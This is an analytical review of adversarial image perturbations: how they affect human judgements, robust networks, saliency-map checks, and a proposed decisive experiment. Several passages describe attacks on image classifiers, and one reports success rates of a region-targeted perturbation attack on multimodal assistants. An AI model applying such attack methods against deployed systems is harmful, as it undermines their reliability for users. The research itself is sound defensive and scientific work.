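A shift of two percentage points is too small to detect in any one person. Each participant probably answered 24 questions at each size, so someone who was guessing would typically score about 10 points above or below 50%. Averaging over 389 people reduces this error to about half a point, so a two-point shift is roughly four times the expected error. The team's own test gave p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons.

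The participants didn't notice the effect either, and typically felt their choices were arbitrary, according to Elsayed and Mozer (2024) in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*. This fits a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They did poorly at perturbation sizes 1 and 2, recognised most perturbed images from size 4 and got over 80% right at size 8. The survey used other photographs and attacks on single networks, and some people may call any slightly grainy picture perturbed. Still, it suggests that a perturbation of size 2 can influence choices even though most people can't tell whether it is there. People usually noticed perturbations at size 8, but that doesn't mean the perturbations changed what the birds looked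 like.

In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the paired experiments, showed the audience a pair of images at size 2. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one perturbed towards "cat". That is a 60 to 40 split, compared with 52% in the experiment, but he used a single pair, and audience members could see how others voted. He fears that AI will make targeted manipulation of people possible and sees these results as a hint of it. The evidence for this is thin so far, because the experiments forced people to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and nobody has shown that such a perturbation changes a decision people care about.

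### Perturbations with more edges

In Experiment 5, the only one in the series to examine visible structure, the team compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from self-attention networks. Self-attention networks, such as vision transformers, can combine information from patches anywhere in the image. The team trained both kinds of network on the same data, and their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

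In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from convolutional and self-attention networks differed little in their effect on people's choices. People chose the version that matched the question on 51.5% of trials with convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with self-attention ones (p = 0.062). In Experiment 5, 396 people compared the two kinds side by side. They saw two versions of a photograph, both perturbed towards the same class at size 16, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version about 61% of the time.

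Veerabadran and colleagues suspected that the self-attention networks, like people, rely more on shape than the convolutional networks do. On the 2018 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the self-attention networks chose the shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional ones 41.7%. The gap is small, and both kinds of network still chose texture more often than shape.

The self-attention perturbations also seemed to follow the edges of objects more closely. To measure this, the team smoothed each perturbation with a bilateral filter, which keeps strong edges, then ran the Canny detector and counted the edge pixels. The self-attention perturbations had significantly more. People's preferences were also stronger when the difference in edge count was larger (correlation 0.16).

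A correlation of 0.16 is weak. The squared correlation is 0.026, so differences in edge strength account for about 2.6% of the variation in people's preferences (measured in ranks), or between 0.4% and 6% given the correlation's 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.25. If we picked two image pairs at random and guessed that the one with the larger difference in edge strength also had the stronger preference, we would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random variation in people's answers probably lowers the correlation somewhat, but most of the preference must still come from something else.

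The correlation also doesn't show that the edges caused even this small part, because the team didn't change the edges while keeping the rest of the perturbation the same. A perturbation that looks more like a cat might have more edges because cats have outlines, but people might be responding to its fur or colours. The count includes every strong edge in the perturbation, so it doesn't measure how well the edges line up with the object in the photograph. Some of the edges might come from the borders between the patches that self-attention networks use.

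There is also a simpler explanation for the preference: people who saw no cat in either picture may have chosen the one in which they could see more of anything. Experiment 5 always asked about the class that both versions were perturbed towards, without the change of question that makes Experiment 4 convincing. The team found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two kinds of image, but a pattern can be more noticeable without being brighter or higher in contrast. This would help explain why the preference was so large when the two kinds of perturbation had differed by only one point in the earlier test, although the perturbation sizes may also have played a part. Asking the same participants which version looked more like a truck would have helped to test the simpler explanation.

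### Larger shifts from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported much stronger effects on human judgements in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with different amounts of adversarial training. The 119 participants viewed images for 200 milliseconds each, without a mask, and assigned each image to one of nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

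The perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30 on the 0 to 1 scale. For a 224 × 224 image, this is a typical change of

30 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 20 levels

At this size, untargeted perturbations from a robust network led people to choose a wrong class about 90% of the time. With targeted perturbations, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

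Two controls show that the amount of change alone doesn't explain the shift in people's judgements. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise of the same length as the perturbations raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target class, up to the same length, didn't make people choose that class more often, so the robust network's perturbations were far more effective than blending.

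The targeted effect didn't depend on the photographs. It was 55% for pictures from the internet and social media, and 51% for new pictures of the same nine classes from another source. When the attack started from pure noise, it reached 70%, although for some classes the results often didn't look convincing.

The ordinary network's failure seems to conflict with the paired experiments, in which perturbations from ordinary networks did influence people. Differences in method probably explain this. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together, and their task could detect a two-point shift in nearly 400 people. A test in which 119 people chose among nine options, with the original dog still in plain view, would easily miss a shift that small.

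It is less clear whether the robust network's perturbations count as adversarial for people. The definition that Elsayed and colleagues used assumes that the true class stays the same, which is hard to defend if nine out of ten people no longer see a dog. The experiment may instead show how few changes it takes to turn one picture into another. Wichmann and Geirhos wanted to see an effect at about 2.5 levels, so 20 would presumably not satisfy them. The effect was weaker at smaller sizes, and perturbations from the best robust network had to reach a length of about 9, or 6 levels, before people chose the target class more than 10% of the time. People needed about twice as much perturbation as another robust network of the same kind to be misled equally often.

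The robust perturbations are the most promising material for studying visible structure, because they contain patterns that people can name and their effects are large enough to measure part by part. But Gaziv and colleagues tested only whole perturbations, so their results don't show whether a new outline, a new texture or both made people see a crab.

### Making objects easier to recognise

The same technique can also help people classify images correctly. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to perturb photographs of animals towards their correct class. They showed each image for 17 milliseconds to 62 people, who chose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% with perturbations of L2 length 20, and improved most for photographs that the network predicted would be difficult.

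Talbot and colleagues also tried three standard photo enhancements, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting and a method that increases local contrast. None improved accuracy significantly, although they changed the pixels more than the robust network's perturbations did, with average lengths of 26 to 106. This bears on the worry that people in Experiment 2 might just prefer a sharper cat. Better contrast alone didn't help people recognise animals, at least in such a short time and with these methods, so the network's perturbations must have done something more specific to the class.

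In a second task, people learned to tell four similar species of moth apart. One group trained on enhanced photographs, with the enhancement fading out over the training, and a control group trained on ordinary photographs. On new, unmodified photographs, the first group was 58% accurate and the control group 47%, where chance was 25%. Training on the same enhanced photographs in shuffled order gave 53% accuracy.

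The enhanced moth photographs give an unusually clear example of visible structure, because the perturbation enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one species. In a photograph from the animal task, it blurred or nearly erased some buffalo standing behind an antelope. Talbot and colleagues suggest that the changes draw attention to useful features or remove distracting ones. Either would explain why people could later do better on ordinary photographs, but the team hadn't tested the larger spots on their own. A fairly easy test would show one group of learners moths with only the spots enlarged, and another group the enhanced moths with the spots restored to their original size.

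Researchers have also begun to look for similar effects in the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacked models that predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Small perturbations disrupted the predictions of models built on ordinary networks. In models built on robust networks, they shifted the predictions in ways that fit what each area is known to respond to. Most of the perturbations were of size 5 or less, which people in a pilot test couldn't detect. The study didn't measure how real brains respond to the perturbed images.

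### Where robust networks and people disagree

If perturbations from robust networks change what people see, these networks may classify images much as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images on which two robust networks disagree. Each network had a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program adjusted the input of an image generator until both networks were confident in their own targets. The results are therefore new pictures of object-like things, not perturbed photographs.

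The team made 1,008 of these images with four robust networks (two convolutional networks and two transformers). Sixty people chose between the two target classes for each image they saw, without a time limit, and ten people judged each image. On images designed to make two of the networks disagree, each network matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks matched people's answers no better than chance even when people said they were certain.

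The result of about 50% is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. On every image, one network answers "lion" and the other "race car", so a person's answer always matches exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore has to be close to 50%. The experiment could have found one network that agreed with people most of the time while the others didn't, but it found no such network.

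The results for other networks are more informative, because nothing forces them towards 50%. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 further robust networks on the same images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people. The most robust of them matched people no better than the rest. The images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

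People sometimes disagree about what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate nearly 20,000 images of ambiguous digits. After 246 people classified them, it collected the images that people read differently. For images like these, an average shift can hide that some people see a 3 and others an 8.

The findings of Reznik and Gaziv can be reconciled. A targeted attack on a robust network keeps adding evidence for "crab" until the network is very confident, and by then many people see a crab too. For this to happen, some of the same changes must make a picture more crab-like to both the network and people, but the two need not switch from "dog" to "crab" at the same point or agree about a strange picture that lies far from any photograph. Adversarial training only makes a network's answers stable within a small distance of its training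 images, and the images in the 2026 experiment were not limited to that range.

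## Why looking at a perturbed image does not reveal the mechanism

A pattern that people can see in a perturbation may have nothing to do with why the perturbation works. The network may not respond to the pattern, or the pattern may stand out only because someone magnified it. Elsayed and colleagues named their four patterns without a controlled experiment, and nobody appears to have run a complete one since, although it wouldn't be especially difficult to design.

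### Visible changes that do nothing

A gradient-sign attack changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. If the changes beside a cat's ear happen to form a neat arc, the arc will look as strong as any other part of the perturbation, even if the network would give the same answer without it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much each part of an image matters to an attack. They divided images into an 8 × 8 grid, prevented the attack from changing some of the squares and recorded how large a perturbation it then needed. A square is important if excluding it forces much larger changes elsewhere. Its importance depends on which other squares the attack can change, so they averaged over many combinations using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

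In a photograph of a girl, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, but the important squares were mostly on her face. With L2 attacks, the largest changes usually fell on the important squares. On an overlap score where 1 means identical maps, the two attacks' importance maps averaged 0.68 to 0.76 across three networks and four image collections, while their maps of perturbation size averaged only 0.47 to 0.67. Each average comes from just ten images. Still, the two attacks seem to depend on similar parts of the image while looking quite different, so the size of a visible change is a poor guide to its importance under an L-infinity limit.

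### Magnification and hindsight

Many perturbations are invisible until magnified. Elsayed and colleagues note that the well-known perturbation that makes a classifier label a panda as a "gibbon" is smaller than one brightness level, so a standard 8-bit image file can't store it. People who see it magnified recognise no meaningful structure.

Magnification can also change which parts of a perturbation stand out. Suppose a perturbation consists of speckle of ±8 levels and a faint arc of 2 levels. Magnifying it tenfold on a mid-grey background turns these into 80 and 20 levels, so the speckle is still four times as strong. Magnifying it fiftyfold would give 400 and 100, but a pixel at 128 can rise by only 127 levels. The speckle therefore appears at 127 and the arc at 100, which makes them look almost equally strong. The magnified picture also leaves out the photograph, whose texture might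 have hidden the arc.

Viewers usually know the target class before they look, which makes it easier to find something that fits. In the experiments with fooling images, people agreed with the network far more often when they had only two labels to choose from. Someone who already knows that the target is "dog" has only one label to consider, and can easily see a curved line near a cat's head as a drooping ear. A fairer test would show people magnified perturbations without naming the target, mix in some flipped ones, and ask them to choose from a long list of labels.

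Patterns can be hard to describe even without a target class in mind. The changes made by Warnecke and Rieck's learned filters followed the structure of a shirt in one photograph but seemed randomly scattered in others. They concluded that a pattern is hard to find by visual inspection alone.

### Many perturbations for the same mistake

An attacker can usually fool a network on the same image with many different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random points within the size limit, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones, with angles close to 90° between them, yet they raised the loss by very similar amounts. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that, for 30% of 500 images tested, an ordinary Inception-v3 network had more than 50 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled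 it.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats this as a geometry problem, assuming that the loss is nearly linear. Suppose the best perturbation of the allowed L2 length raises the loss by 10, but an increase of 2 is enough to cause an error. Any perturbation of the same length whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient will then do. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can add up to at most 1, and 0.2² is 0.04, so there is room for 25 such perturbations:

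number of perpendicular perturbations ≤ (largest possible increase / increase needed)²

An attacker can even choose the allowed directions at random. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of such an attack depends almost entirely on one quantity:

ε · (allowed dimensions / all dimensions)^(1/q)

An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as large under an L2 limit, where q is 2, and a hundred times as large under an L-infinity limit, where q is 1.

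If one successful perturbation contains an arc beside the cat's ear, the arc probably isn't necessary for the error, because many other perturbations will work without it. But a broader kind of structure could still be necessary. For example, two perpendicular perturbations could both work by altering the cat's fur in different patterns.

### Why perturbations follow the picture

An attack can trace an object's outline even if the network has learned nothing about objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explain why with a single-layer network. It slides one small filter over the image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest.

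A row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, 1 and −2 for the left, middle and right pixel, and suppose the row continues with the same values at both ends:

| Pixel value | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the flat areas, every filter position is active and the gradient is 1. Near the edge, two positions give negative results and become inactive, so the gradient changes. A perturbation computed from this gradient would mark the edge clearly, even though the filter is untrained.

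Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers. The gradient doesn't have to be largest at the edges. In the ordinary Swin Transformer described earlier, it tended to be larger in flat areas, but a perturbation that avoids edges still follows the picture as closely as one that traces them.

### Maps that survive randomised weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps for the same problem. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 network with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot when its weights are randomized.

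| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change at each pixel | Map changed (passed) |
| GradCAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changed (passed) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each layer on the way back | Map barely changed (failed) |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Map barely changed (failed) |
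| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Looked similar, but lost its original signs |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed as the image fades in, times pixel value | Looked similar, but lost its original signs |

The maps that failed were also the ones most like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who see highlighted edges may take them for an explanation because the edges fit what they expect.

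In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which would look plausible to a casual viewer.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to perturbations. A bird remained visible in these maps after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero almost at once. The bird remained visible largely because the maps multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If a white digit stands on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, even when the gradient is random. The signs are crucial to an attack because reversing all of them would leave the same outlines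 visible under magnification but, to a first approximation, make the network more confident in the correct answer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise the test because a digit is often the only thing in its image, so good maps for a trained and a random network could both show the digit. They made a harder task by putting two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the one from a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

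Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise would easily pass these checks, because two noisy maps never look alike. They also found that randomising only the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can. When they replaced parts of the image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output better than the plain gradient did.

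Recent results differ on how much explanation maps change when a network's weights are randomised. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), maps from two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, kept a structural correlation of about 0.86 on two networks with randomised weights, because both methods first divide the image into regions that follow its contents. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes maps that look like the output of an edge detector, but the areas they selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only 4% on 100 ImageNet photographs.

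A map can therefore look like edges whether or not it depends on what the network has learned. Perturbations do depend on the weights, since the plain gradient passed the test, but the outline people notice in one may still come mainly from the photograph.

### A chest X-ray and a butterfly

Researchers can easily read an explanation into a magnified perturbation. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, for example, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) attacked a DenseNet-121 network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They magnified the perturbations tenfold and saw structured noise "concentrated in anatomically informative regions". From this they concluded that the attack selectively disrupts the textures most useful for recognising COVID-19.

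The formula given for the attack is the gradient-sign method, which adds or subtracts the same amount at each pixel before clipping. Any concentration that people see must therefore come mostly from the arrangement of the additions and subtractions, or from clipping in black areas. It is not evidence that the attack made larger changes to diseased tissue.

The study's other results better show how fragile the network is. Gabriel and Yusuf tested 15 perturbation sizes, including zero, on 150 X-rays. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at the smallest non-zero size, which they describe as 2.1% of the intensity range, and to 34.7% at the largest, about the same as guessing. At the smallest size, accuracy fell most on normal X-rays, from 78% to 42%. A vote over five shifted or mirrored copies of each image raised overall accuracy to 72.7%.

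Blurring the attacked X-rays as a defence lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, and Gabriel and Yusuf argue that blurring destroys fine texture that the network needs. This is plausible, but they report no accuracy for blurred clean X-rays. Even if the network needs fine texture, that wouldn't show that the attack worked by changing the texture of diseased tissue. The image collection includes outlines of the lungs and the infected areas, so they could have tested the perturbation inside and outside those areas fairly easily.

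The second paper, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), concerns models that describe images in words. It shows magnified perturbations that follow a parrot's plumage and beak and the texture of a butterfly's wings because the method puts them there. The method covers parts of the image, records how much a model's description changes, and then allows larger perturbations in the parts that changed it most when covered. The butterfly image therefore shows that the method placed the perturbations where it was meant to, not that the attack discovered a weakness in wing texture.

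Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested whether steering the noise toward important regions helps. Without the map of those regions, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two earlier attacks, whose noise was less concentrated there, succeeded on GPT-5 96% and 92% of the time. So noise on the wings is not needed to fool GPT-5, though location seems to matter a lot for Claude.

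Another test is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 result. Spreading the perturbation almost evenly cut success on GPT-5 to about 57%, much lower than when the map was removed altogether. In any case, the method works with square patches, and none of the tests separates the texture in a patch of butterfly wing from its edges and colours.

### Calculating a region's share

A short calculation gives a better estimate of a region's importance than looking at it. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the target class's score and the correct class's score, and δ the perturbation. For a small perturbation, the effect of a region R is roughly the sum over its pixels of gradient times change:

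effect of R ≈ Σ gᵢ · δᵢ, for all pixels i in R

share of R = effect of R / effect of the whole perturbation

Take an invented grey image of 10,000 pixels, of which 2,000 (20%) lie on edges. The network's score for "cat" is 1.5 higher than its score for "dog". A gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by 4 levels:

| Region | Pixels | Average size of gradient, per level | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
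| Edges | 2,000 | 0.0000875 | 0.7 | 35% |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 0.0000406 | 1.3 | 65% |
| Whole image | 10,000 | 0.0000500 | 2.0 | 100% |

The whole perturbation moves the scores by 2.0, so "dog" wins by 0.5. Edge pixels are more sensitive than average, each contributing about 2.2 times as much as a pixel elsewhere, but nearly two thirds of the effect comes from outside the edges. Neither part changes the answer when applied alone, since "cat" stays ahead by 0.8 with only the edge part and by 0.2 with only the rest. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that neither part has any effect.

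Each region's share of the effect also depends on the attack. An L2 attack makes each change proportional to the gradient, so a pixel's effect grows with the square of its gradient. If the gradients within each region are about the same size, the edges' share rises from 35% to 54% for the same photograph and network. A statement such as "edges cause a third of the effect" therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of perturbation. Some regions may have negative shares, especially if the perturbation came from another network.

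The formula fails when the gradient changes noticeably between the clean and the perturbed image. Suppose a unit in the network has an input of −10 and passes on only positive values. The edge and texture parts of a perturbation each raise the input by 8. Either part alone leaves the input at −2 and the output at zero, but together they bring the input and output to 6. The formula still assigns each part an effect of zero, because the gradient at the clean image is zero.

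Averaging the gradient along the straight path from the clean image to the perturbed one improves the estimate. This is integrated gradients, starting from the clean photograph instead of a blank image. The unit is active for the last 37.5% of the path, so each part gets 8 × 0.375 = 3, and the total is correctly 6. However, the average does not show that each part has an effect only when the other is present.

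The pixels of a perturbation often seem to work together. Wang and colleagues grouped pixels by how strongly they worked together, and the groups often didn't match anything a person would name. One covered a girl's neck, her hair and some unrelated areas. In adversarially trained networks, 79% to 90% of the groups lay mainly on the object, compared with 56% to 69% in ordinary networks. Grouping pixels this way is useful for finding promising regions, but the experimenter still has to add and remove parts of the perturbation to find out what they do.

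### An experiment that could decide

Each existing experiment covers part of the problem. Warnecke and Rieck compared their edge attack with equally strong noise, Menn and colleagues compared the inside of an object's outline with the background, and Veerabadran and colleagues found a weak correlation between edge strength and people's preferences. A decisive experiment would change one kind of structure at a time and test networks and people on the same images.

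The experimenter should sort the pixels of each clean photograph by fixed rules before computing any perturbation. Pixels within three pixels of a strong edge count as "edge", other pixels with high local contrast as "texture", and the rest as "smooth". Edges and textures can also be dark, so each group should be split into a dark half and a bright half, making six groups. The edge pixels should also be divided by whether the perturbation weakens or strengthens the edge.

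The perturbations should come from both ordinary and robust networks. Those from robust networks affect people more, but results based on them might not apply to ordinary attacks. For every photograph, the experimenter makes one version with the perturbation in only one type of region, such as edges, textures or dark areas, and another with the perturbation everywhere else. The perturbation should fade gradually at the borders between regions, since a sharp cut would create new edges.

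A fair comparison also requires changes with the same number of pixels and the same L2 norm in each group. Matching the changes by visibility instead requires a separate set of images. In a preliminary test, the experimenter would adjust each part until people could pick the altered image from two 75% of the time. By the image-coding formula for just noticeable differences, equally visible changes would be 2.5 times as large where the surrounding brightness is 40 as where it is 180.

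Each part of the perturbation needs two controls. For the flipped control, the experimenter mirrors the whole perturbation and then cuts out the same group of pixels. Cutting first would move the edge part off the edges. For the scrambled control, the experimenter divides the part into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and reverses the sign of the changes in a random half of the blocks. This keeps the location and strength of the changes, but their first-order effects on the network should roughly cancel.

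The experimenter would test both the attacked networks and new ones, recording each network's answer and the change in its scores. People would do two tasks. In one, they would name a briefly shown object, which measures errors. In the other, they would compare two versions of a photograph, with the question switching between two classes as in Experiment 4 by Veerabadran and colleagues.

The experiment with people could require many answers. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, the experimenter would need about 9,800 answers each for a part and its control to detect a difference of two percentage points between them. A difference of ten points would require only about 400 for each. This is a strong reason to start with robust networks.

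The results would bear on the 2018 patterns as follows:

| Pattern | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted edges | Weakening edges causes more errors than strengthening them or making equal changes elsewhere | Equal changes elsewhere cause as many errors, and removing the weakened edges makes no difference |
| Strengthened edges | Strengthening edges moves answers towards the target class more than either control does | The controls move answers just as much |
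| Modified texture | The texture part moves answers towards the target class more than either control does | The controls do as well, and the perturbation loses nothing without its texture part |
| Dark regions | Changes of equal size have more effect in dark areas than in bright ones with similar edges and texture | Changes of equal size have no more effect in dark areas |

If small changes affect people more in dark regions because they look larger there, the extra effect should disappear once the changes are equally visible in dark and bright regions. The dark-region claim gives no reason to expect such an effect in networks.

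The image changes that cause errors could easily differ between networks and people. Weakened edges might cause most of the human errors, while speckle in bright, smooth areas causes most of the network's. None of the four patterns would then explain much of the network effect, however clearly people could see them.

The changes on edge pixels include fine speckle as well as any visible break in the outline. Even after a positive result, the experimenter would have to separate the two, for instance by spatial frequency, and test them again.
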